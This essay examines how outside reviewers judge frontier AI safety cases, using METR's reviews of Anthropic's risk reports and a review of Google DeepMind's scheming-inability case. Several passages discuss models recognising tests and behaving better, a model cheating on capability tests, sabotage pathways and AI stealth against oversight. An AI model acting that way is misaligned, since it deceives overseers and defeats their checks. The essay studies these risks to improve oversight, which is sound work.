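# Consistency and confidentiality in third-party reviews of frontier AI safety cases

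## What reviewers of AI safety cases decide, and why they may disagree

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. They have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and, since about 2024, to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind now write safety cases, or documents that do much the same job, and people outside the companies review them.

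These third-party reviewers mostly work at the developer's invitation. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described evaluators who still had no uniform rules. Nothing in this arrangement ensures that reviewers' conclusions agree, and because much of the evidence is confidential, outsiders often cannot tell whether they do.

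### A small safety case

In an invented example, a company wants to sell online access to a new model, Alder. Its staff worry that Alder might help someone make a biological weapon, so they write a safety case with one top claim and two sub-claims.

- Top claim: selling access to Alder for the next six months will add no more than a negligible amount to the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people.
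  - Sub-claim about novices: Alder takes a person without training in biology little further than a search engine would. Evidence: 60 volunteers, half of them using Alder and half a search engine, wrote plans for growing a dangerous microbe, and experts graded the plans.
  - Sub-claim about filters: the service blocks nearly all requests for such help. Evidence: hired testers attacked the filters for two weeks and found three ways through, and the company closed all three.

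*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the Alder case, the objective is the limit on added risk, and the scope is six months of paid access. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. The Alder case uses the word "negligible", but the paper's sketch gives a numerical threshold, under which a risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least one in ten million.

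Frontier developers more often publish risk reports than safety cases. In these reports they set out their risks and their reasons for judging them acceptable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, covering the ways its models might cause a catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can do, the protections in place and the risk that remains. A safety case contains most of the same parts, and a risk report often serves as one. But the policy does not require a branching layout of claims, so a reviewer may have to reconstruct the argument before judging it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists this task, which safety engineers call "industrial archaeology", among the difficulties of manual review. Anthropic also undertakes to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which the Alder case does not cover.

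### What a reviewer can conclude

A reviewer of the Alder case could be deciding any of three things.

One is whether the argument is valid, meaning that the top claim must be true if the sub-claims are. This argument is not valid, because both sub-claims could be true while a trained biologist gets a great deal of help from the few requests the filters miss, or while a thief copies the model and runs it without filters. Safety engineers call each of these possibilities a defeater, a specific doubt that undermines a step in the case if left unanswered.

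Reviewers also decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The trial in the Alder case is small, with thirty people in each group, and writing a plan is easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. A reviewer might accept the logic of a repaired Alder case but still find that the trial supports it too weakly. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, made roughly this kind of finding about an Anthropic risk report when it judged that part of the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Such a finding does not establish whether the risk is high or low, and the reviewer may even believe that the developer's conclusion is true.

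The remaining question is whether the risk is acceptable. Even if the argument is valid, the evidence is good, and everyone agrees that Alder adds one chance in a million, somebody still has to decide whether that is low enough. Further testing of Alder will not settle this.

These questions overlap somewhat. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a scheme from the assurance specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that separates doubts about logic, doubts about evidence, and doubts about steps that are logically valid but unsound in the context of use. Hired testers found three holes in Alder's filters in two weeks, and the company closed them. Thousands of paying customers might still find more in six months. That doubt is of the third kind, but two reviewers could easily classify it differently.

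Reviewers tend to be asked about reasoning and evidence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of AI developers, describes a "confirmatory" assessment as a check on the accuracy, completeness and soundness of the developer's own work. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous the analysis is, where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. A reviewer who thought the risk was not worth taking could include that as a disagreement, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* covers another type of review, which checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company can pass even if that framework is far too lax.

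So reviewers need to make clear which question their determination answers. A determination is a reviewer's recorded conclusion on a case, together with the reasons for it. One reviewer can find the Alder argument valid and another can find the risk unacceptable without contradicting each other, but a headline reporting one approval and one rejection would suggest a contradiction.

### Three kinds of consistency

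People who ask for consistent reviews may want quite different things.

They may want a single reviewer to judge a case in September as it would have judged the same case in March. This is hard to check because the same case rarely comes back. If a reviewer accepted Alder's volunteer trial in March and rejects a similar trial in September, its standards may have drifted, or it may have learned over the summer that such trials mislead. Without written reasons, an outsider can't tell which.

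People who want consistent reviews may want two reviewers to reach the same conclusion on the same case. Researchers can measure this directly by giving both reviewers the same file and having them work separately. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports results from a related and probably easier task, in which two assessors scored 30 AI security controls against a written scale from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores 60% of the time. Their disagreements clustered on controls that were described in documents but had no separate evidence for an assessor to inspect. Reviewers of whole safety cases, who have no common scale, are unlikely to agree more often.

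One reason to expect reviewers to disagree is that they use different methods. Of the 19 practitioners in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), which covers safety cases and similar arguments about security or reliability, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. A reviewer with a checklist might note that the Alder file contains a volunteer trial and move on, while one looking for defeaters would ask about the thief.

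Reviewers also have to fill gaps the developer left. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that DeepMind had promised to avoid "severe harm" without defining it, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Another team could have set the threshold at 10,000 deaths and, in good faith, reached a different conclusion.

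Professional background probably matters too. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases argue mainly from tests around the time of release, whereas safety engineers expect a case to follow a system from early design to retirement. An aviation engineer would want to know what the company did during Alder's training to keep dangerous knowledge out, while a machine-learning researcher might not notice that the file doesn't cover this. Neither can rely much on the underlying science. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI.

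The remaining kind of consistency is treating similar cases from different developers alike. If a rival company submits a model much like Alder with a trial much like Alder's, it should get the same decision. This is difficult because companies set their own limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) compared their frameworks and found that only Meta had thresholds defined by outcomes, and that xAI had numerical thresholds that covered a narrow range of risks. A reviewer who holds each company to its own limit could pass one model and fail a nearly identical one, and apply the relevant limit correctly both times.

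Outsiders have little evidence to check this with. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same weeks, which is about the best opportunity for comparison so far. But METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies, partly to preserve its working relationships with them.

Reviewers can be consistent in all these ways and still be wrong. One who approved every case would be steady, would agree with anyone else who did the same, and would treat all developers alike. A more realistic worry is that reviewers miss the same problem. If Alder could recognise that it was being tested and hold back, two careful reviewers would read the same trial results, agree that novices gain little, and both be mistaken. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR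 how hard it is to ensure that test results mean much outside the test setting. Agreement between reviewers who have read the same developer's data is therefore rather weak evidence about the model. Disagreement is more informative because, if both reviewers answered the same question, at least one has made a mistake that somebody can look for.

### Why no earlier review binds a later one

Courts treat similar cases alike partly through precedent. A binding precedent is an earlier decision that later decision-makers must follow. In England and the United States, a trial judge must apply a rule of law set by the appeal court above, even if the judge thinks the rule is mistaken. A persuasive precedent, such as a ruling from another country's courts, is one that later decision-makers may weigh but need not follow.

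Binding precedent depends on a higher authority that corrects decision-makers when they depart from a rule, access to the reasons for past decisions, and rules that last long enough to apply to a second case. AI review lacks most of these. Reviewers of safety cases answer to no common tribunal, and neither developers nor members of the public can appeal a reviewer's decision to a higher body. Most engagements rest on a contract or an invitation, and a contract between METR and Anthropic creates no duties for another organisation that reviews Google. Thresholds also differ by company, so a ruling that one developer's evidence met its threshold may not apply to another developer.

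The rules and the models also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. By the time another reviewer could cite a determination made under the first version, the company might have reworded the commitment and superseded the model that the determination concerned.

Persuasive precedent needs much less, because any reviewer can read a published review and adopt its reasoning or explain what is wrong with it without permission. Anthropic favours something stronger in the long run, arguing in its policy that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. A body with that power could build up its own precedents. For now, the company describes outside review as an experiment, without well-established organisations or procedures.

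### Trade secrets and dangerous information

A precedent is persuasive because of the reasons given for it. In a review of Alder, those reasons would describe how the company trained the model and how its filters work, and the company may regard much of that as a trade secret.

The United States Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 relies on a federal definition of trade secrets that covers almost any form of business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also of 2016, sets three conditions: people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or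 have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The two definitions usually give the same result. An unpublished training method would very likely qualify as a trade secret under both. An embarrassing fact, such as the company having taken a month to close one of the holes in Alder's filters, would be less likely to qualify, because embarrassment alone is not commercial value. A contract can still require a reviewer to keep such a fact confidential, and Anthropic's grounds for redaction include "other confidential business information" as well as trade secrets.

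The requirement of reasonable steps explains why developers insist on confidentiality agreements. A company can keep its legal protection for a training method if it shows the method to a reviewer under a duty of confidence, but loses that protection if it publishes the method. Anthropic reserves the right to withhold material from its reviewers if sharing it would endanger the legal right to treat it as confidential, though it expects this to be uncommon.

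Neither definition depends on whether the information is dangerous. The three tricks that got past Alder's filters might be very useful to someone planning an attack but of little use to a competitor. Competitors would be interested in the cost of training Alder, but publishing that figure would hurt nobody. When Anthropic (2025) published its pilot risk report, it said it had redacted some passages because they would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others because they were too commercially sensitive for the public benefit to justify publishing them. The owner of a trade secret can agree to its publication, but neither consent nor removing the company's name makes instructions for an attack safer to publish.

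Sometimes both grounds apply to the same passage. In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted study of how fast AI development was speeding up inside Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would also risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. Readers of the public version cannot judge how much weight each reason deserves, because that depends on the redacted text.

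### Determinations without names

An anonymised determination is published without the details that identify the party reviewed. Tax authorities already publish rulings in this form. An entry on Alder might read: "A developer relied on a written exercise with 60 volunteers to show that its model gave novices little help. The reviewer found the evidence insufficient because nobody had attempted the laboratory work." Another reviewer could follow or reject that reasoning, and another developer could design a better trial, without either knowing whose model it was. With enough entries, outsiders could begin to check whether reviewers treat similar cases the same way.

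No organisation appears to publish anonymised determinations on AI safety cases yet. The closest example is probably METR's exercise with the four companies. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and it let the companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. But the public report names all four participants, and its overall assessment concerns AI agents across the industry. The individual reports, which a later reviewer would consult for precedent, stayed private.

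## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk, two of them in two versions. If precedent is forming anywhere in the review of AI safety cases, it should be visible in these reviews, because they all involve the same reviewer and developer and METR gave its reasons.

METR's first review covered a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions a model takes by itself that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. After two months of drafts and questions, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed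 a second sabotage report, about the model Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the danger from automated research, in which AI systems could carry out research and development, above all on AI itself, without human researchers. It reviewed two parts of the August 2026 risk report in October and November.

### The rating scale

The Opus 4.6 review has the fullest public account of the method. Anthropic had listed eight pathways by which the model might sabotage something important, such as planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or distorting decisions inside a government. It also made four general claims that bear on all the pathways:

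1. Models trained by Anthropic's current practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own.
2. An alignment assessment, which combined simulated scenarios, monitoring and inspection of the model's internal workings, found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
4. The model has limited ability to reason out of sight and to carry out long plans, so it would struggle to do ambitious harm under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

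In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged fifteen claims on three dimensions. Adequacy of information concerns whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or left ambiguities that it could easily clear up by sharing more. Analytical rigour concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic's confidence matched its evidence. Agreement concerns whether METR believed that evidence in the report "or from other sources" strongly supports the claim.

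The first two dimensions share a scale:

- **Sufficient:** METR found no issues, or only minor ones that are unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion.
- **Significant issue(s):** at least one issue creates meaningful uncertainty about the claim or part of it, but leaves the key conclusion standing.
- **Critical issue(s):** at least one issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion.

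METR rated its agreement as "agree", "mostly agree" or "uncertain", without defining these terms. The ratings below are for the report as METR first received it, on 11 February 2026.

| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 carry a very low, though more than negligible, risk of catastrophe | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
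| Other models that the report covers carry a low risk too | Significant issue(s) | Not applicable | Mostly agree |
| Low risk on all eight pathways means low sabotage risk overall | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Low risk on each of pathways 1, 4 and 8 (widespread underperformance on safety research, poisoned training data, sabotage of government decisions) | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
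| Low risk on each of the five other pathways | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| General claim 1 (training) | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| General claim 2 (assessment found nothing) | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| General claim 3 (model could not hide its goals) | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| General claim 4 (limited abilities) | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |

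Eight of the fifteen claims had a significant issue with rigour, and none had a significant issue with information. Overall, then, METR thought Anthropic presented its evidence clearly but drew stronger conclusions than the evidence supported.

### Agreeing with a conclusion the report did not establish

METR had two main objections. One was that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them, which would weaken the alignment assessment. METR had seen the model misbehave elsewhere, counting 19 runs in which it cheated during tests of the length of software tasks it could complete. METR counted five such runs for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but had not checked the two models in the same way. The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

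Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because it accepted the case on five of the eight pathways. It thought a weak alignment assessment undermined the case only on pathways 1, 4 and 8. METR also had evidence from outside the report, since by the time of the review the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities. METR wrote that it would have been less confident without this evidence.

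The gap between Anthropic's evidence and the conclusion was wider in METR's May review. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in key domains. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the model was not close to full automation, but marked as "uncertain" the claim that this was enough to treat the risk as low, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction. The reviewers still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. They relied substantially on METR's own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field.

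Whether METR labels an issue "critical" depends partly on evidence outside the report. The label applies only if the issue makes METR significantly disagree with the conclusion, and METR judges the conclusion using everything it knows. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more, and would have classed some issues as critical if the answers fell short. A reviewer who read the same report before the model's release could therefore have labeled the same flaw more harshly without disagreeing with METR about the report itself. METR discloses its outside evidence, and readers would need the same from other reviewers to compare labels across reviews.

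### One survey, reviewed twice

METR judged the same staff survey in both March and May, which is rare for a reviewer. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could take over a junior researcher's job within three months, given some improvement to the software and tools around it. At first, three answered that this was "likely" and two said it was already possible. Anthropic went back to those five, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do this.

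In the March review, METR objected that this follow-up might have pressured the five to change their minds, and called the issue minor. METR repeated the objection in May and again called it minor, although by then it had read summaries of the follow-up conversations and seen no sign of strong pressure.

But METR had also now seen the questionnaire, which gave it new and more serious objections. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as under 50%. Sixteen such answers are compatible with a probability of 2% or 45%, so they are weak evidence that a risk is very low. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR rated the missing lower options a significant issue and the slanted framing a minor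 one.

Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR therefore objected, in its original May review, that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's own March review had made the same mistake, saying that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. A reviewer who cited the March review in April for the facts of the survey would have repeated the error. METR corrected it by questioning Anthropic further, which another organisation reading METR's published text could not have done.

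### Five redactions and four tests

METR saw the Opus 4.6 report unredacted, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. METR put the cuts to four tests:

- **Scope:** what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly?
- **Balance:** do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
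- **Materiality:** do any of the cuts matter to METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic justified four of the five marked redactions as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR thought the intellectual-property label was appropriate overall, but noted that one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It would have described the fifth redaction as protecting both public safety and operational security. On balance, METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little harm. METR also found that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

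The four criteria appear to have come from Anthropic. METR wrote in the pilot review that it had been "asked to assess" Anthropic's redactions against them, and it used them again in the later review, citing the pilot in a footnote. METR reached a different conclusion on materiality in the pilot. Anthropic had redacted estimates of how much more effective computing power went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought the redactions were appropriate but considered them material to its assessment, so it recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information. In the final public report, Anthropic disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, and gave some details of how the two Opus models differed.

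Read literally, the materiality test covers only redactions that bear on METR's *disagreements*, so it would allow a redaction that hid METR's main reason for agreeing. METR seems to have applied the test more broadly, but the gap matters because later readers need to see the reasons for an approval at least as much as the reasons for an objection.

### What private correspondence settled

The four tests also apply only to text that Anthropic wrote into the report and then removed, and much of the evidence was never written into it. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and the private answers led it to withdraw three issues and downgrade a fourth. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this information out of the report.

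Readers can reconstruct METR's reasoning on some issues better than on others. METR asked whether the model wrote out its reasoning when it decided to cheat on impossible tasks, and Anthropic replied that the model generally did. On another test, Anthropic had reported only that it failed to draw out the model's full ability, and it privately confirmed to METR that the score was low. METR published both replies, so readers can see why it dropped those issues.

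The downgraded issue is less clear. Anthropic had used AI to scan its reinforcement learning tasks for any that might encourage the model to seek power. METR first rated the missing information about this scan a significant issue, then lowered it to minor after Anthropic sent scan results, the outcome of a human review and further scans. METR's review reports that the scan failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that a basic human check found those no more worrying than the rest, but it doesn't report what the scan found in the other 96%.

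The last issue was that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had. METR wanted an analysis of the cause before treating this as evidence of anything. Anthropic shared "some information about the cause", and METR withdrew the issue. Another reviewer who saw a similar change in another company's model couldn't use this as precedent, because they wouldn't know the reason that satisfied METR.

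Anthropic privately told METR about methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It also said that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. These disclosures made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

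During the pilot, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, several of them about chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the reasoning becomes less useful as a warning. Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR published the checklist without the answers. It had hoped to test the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview before publication.

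### Which version counts

Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR's drafts, and METR then revised its reviews. The number of issues fell each time.

| Report reviewed | Earlier version of the review | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| Automated research, February 2026 report | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

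The two versions for Opus 4.6 are three weeks apart. METR had objected that Anthropic's claim about training assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from learning by reward, when they could plausibly arise in other stages of training too. In its review of the 3 March version, METR removed that issue, and its ratings for claim 1 rose from "significant issue(s)" and "mostly agree" to "sufficient" and "agree". METR also dropped an objection that Anthropic should specify, in testable terms, which abilities sabotage would require. No other rating in the tables changed. The model was already on sale and had not changed between the two versions.

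For the pilot, METR published only its review of the final text and gave the earlier counts in a footnote. Since March it has published reviews of both the original and final texts, and on the page presenting the Opus 4.6 reviews it recommends the review of the original. METR counted six significant issues in the first draft of the pilot report and eight in the first draft of the Opus 4.6 report. A reader who instead compared the published pilot review, which lists three, with the recommended Opus 4.6 review might conclude that Anthropic's arguments had become much worse.

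The updated May review is odder still, because METR wrote it to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. These included a clearer statement about the employee who had not answered and the addition of the word "modest", which was in the survey's description of the improvements to the surrounding software but not in Anthropic's report. METR promised a further update if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinion.

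### The August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of the next risk report under quite different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They began before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

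METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed sixteen days later and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

This looks like a change from May, when METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation. This time the models were newer, METR had far more access, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Because all three changed at once, nobody can tell from the two verdicts whether METR's own standard changed too.

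The redactions also mattered much more than in March, when the redacted material had barely affected METR's view. Alongside the November review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its study of the speed-up inside Anthropic, a subject it had faulted the company for neglecting in May. The reviewers explain that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. They included a table of the important evidence that they could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked them to remove.

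METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. A second reviewer would be most useful for interpreting this evidence, but one working from the public version would see little of it.

### Whether this is precedent

METR has clearly developed a method. It used the same three dimensions, with the same definitions, in the pilot and in the March and May reviews. It also kept the three-step scale, though it renamed the middle step from "non-critical" to "significant issue(s)". It applied the same redaction tests in the pilot and in March, but had no specific redactions to judge in May.

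It is much harder to find a case in which an earlier judgement counts as a *reason* for a later one. The best candidate concerns the scope of Anthropic's conclusion. In the pilot report, Anthropic made that conclusion depend on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The Opus 4.6 report omitted this condition, and METR rated the omission a significant issue, citing the pilot report. But METR was holding Anthropic to the company's own earlier condition and did not cite any of its own earlier judgements.

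The other links between the reviews are weaker. In May, METR used the Opus 4.6 review as a source of facts, drawing on its non-public evidence. It supported its doubts about staff surveys by citing its own randomised trial of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, which is research rather than a determination. The concern about models recognising tests had been a significant issue in the pilot, but when it came up again in March, METR argued it afresh from the new evidence. Perhaps METR saw no need to cite itself, since some of the same people may have worked on both reviews. An outside organisation would have to work out which of METR's earlier views still held.

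The vocabulary is also too loose to support firm conclusions. In the pilot review, METR called the risk of catastrophic sabotage "low" in its summary and, for use inside Anthropic, "very low" in the body. The difference matters because *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that Anthropic's rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low" in August and treats this as an increase in severity. Anthropic also made three general claims in the pilot, four for Opus 4.6 and eight about misalignment in August, so ratings for "claim 3" can't be compared from one report to the next.

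The reviews set a precedent for method but, so far, almost none for substance. Other reviewers could still adopt some of the reasoning as persuasive precedent, such as the objection to the staff survey. A survey whose lowest option is "under 50%" cannot by itself show that a probability is very low. This objection applies to any developer and reveals no trade secrets. By contrast, other reviewers cannot use METR's reason for withdrawing its question about refusals.

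### Second opinions

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes looking for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, reviewed the pilot report in parallel with METR. Bowman and colleagues credit the team's review to Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Anthropic released it together with METR's.

The two reviews of the report can't be used to measure inter-rater agreement, meaning how often independent reviewers reach the same judgement on the same material, because METR had read a draft of the internal review. METR received the report on 20 August 2025 and the draft shortly afterwards, about two months before it published its own review. It also had permission to ask Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, what Apollo had observed when testing an early version of Opus 4. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR again saw a draft by the stress-testing team.

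Reading the internal team's drafts probably improved METR's review, because that team knows where the weak points are. But a reviewer who has seen someone else's objections will tend to look in the same places, so agreement between the two reviews is weak evidence that either is right. In a blind duplicate review, neither team would see the other's work before reaching a conclusion. METR could get some of the benefit of both arrangements by recording its ratings before opening the internal draft.

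More unusually, the August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the misalignment assessment. However good its comments are, Claude is not an independent judge of whether Anthropic's models are misaligned, because Anthropic trained it.

METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report, and wrote that it lacked the relevant expertise. A biosecurity organisation such as SecureBio is better placed to judge them. But it would be answering different questions from different evidence, so there would still be no second opinion to compare with METR's verdict on automated research.

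## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

Barrett and colleagues had little contact with Google DeepMind when they reviewed a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas METR could question Anthropic privately while reviewing its reports. Barrett and colleagues worked from public documents and followed a published method, so another team could repeat their review from the same documents. They set out their findings in April 2026, along with advice on how to conduct such reviews.

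### The argument under review

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. They tried to show only that the model lacked the ability to act covertly on bad aims, not that its aims were good, which would be harder. The argument has two branches.

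- Top claim: the model, as deployed inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had aims its developer did not intend.
  - Requirement claim: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Evidence: published research and DeepMind's own analysis of threats.
  - Inability claim: Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. Evidence: its results on test tasks.

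Stealth here is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in. Lacking either ability is enough to stop the model from causing severe harm, so it cannot cause such harm if both sub-claims are true. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven situational awareness challenges.

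### The team and its method

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Together they had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the intent of the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

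The team used a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing existing assurance cases work poorly for systems driven by machine learning. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes how a developer using the method first builds a sound argument, then looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them, and how somebody finally has to accept any doubts that remain. The goal is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

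The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case to release the model or had published it purely as research. They listed 14 purposes the company might have had, then judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. A team that treated it as exploratory research would probably have been more lenient.

The reviewers also had to define severe harm, because the safety case did not. DeepMind had said elsewhere that severe harms "significantly harm humanity" and that society should set the exact threshold. The reviewers based their definition on New York's RAISE Act, which they read as covering death or severe injury to more than 50 people, and on a British government scale on which severe harm starts at 101 deaths. Their threshold for deaths follows the British scale and is about twice as high as the New York law's.

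Next, the reviewers modelled the system in a diagram with eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who approve the model's work. DeepMind had mainly tested the language model by itself. A model that cannot discover how its surroundings work might still be given the relevant details in a prompt, or build up knowledge by storing what it learns from one session to the next.

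They then assessed criticality, which determines how strong the evidence needs to be. They considered the severity of the possible harm, how many people or systems it could reach, and how easily someone could control it. The reach depended on whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The team judged criticality to be high under either definition.

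To find the defeaters, two members each took one branch of the argument, listed their doubts and criticised each other's work. The published list contains 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already raised in its paper. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that an AI system might act too fast for human overseers to keep up. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither resolved these 10 nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

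### CrowdStrike and the need for stealth

The reviewers objected to DeepMind's argument that an AI system would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging companies, and that AI systems will face comparable oversight. This reasoning depends on the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, which a single counterexample would refute.

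Barrett and colleagues offer the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 as an example of damage caused without expert stealth. The security company distributed a faulty configuration update through a channel that reached millions of computers, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone, which is above their own threshold of $1 billion.

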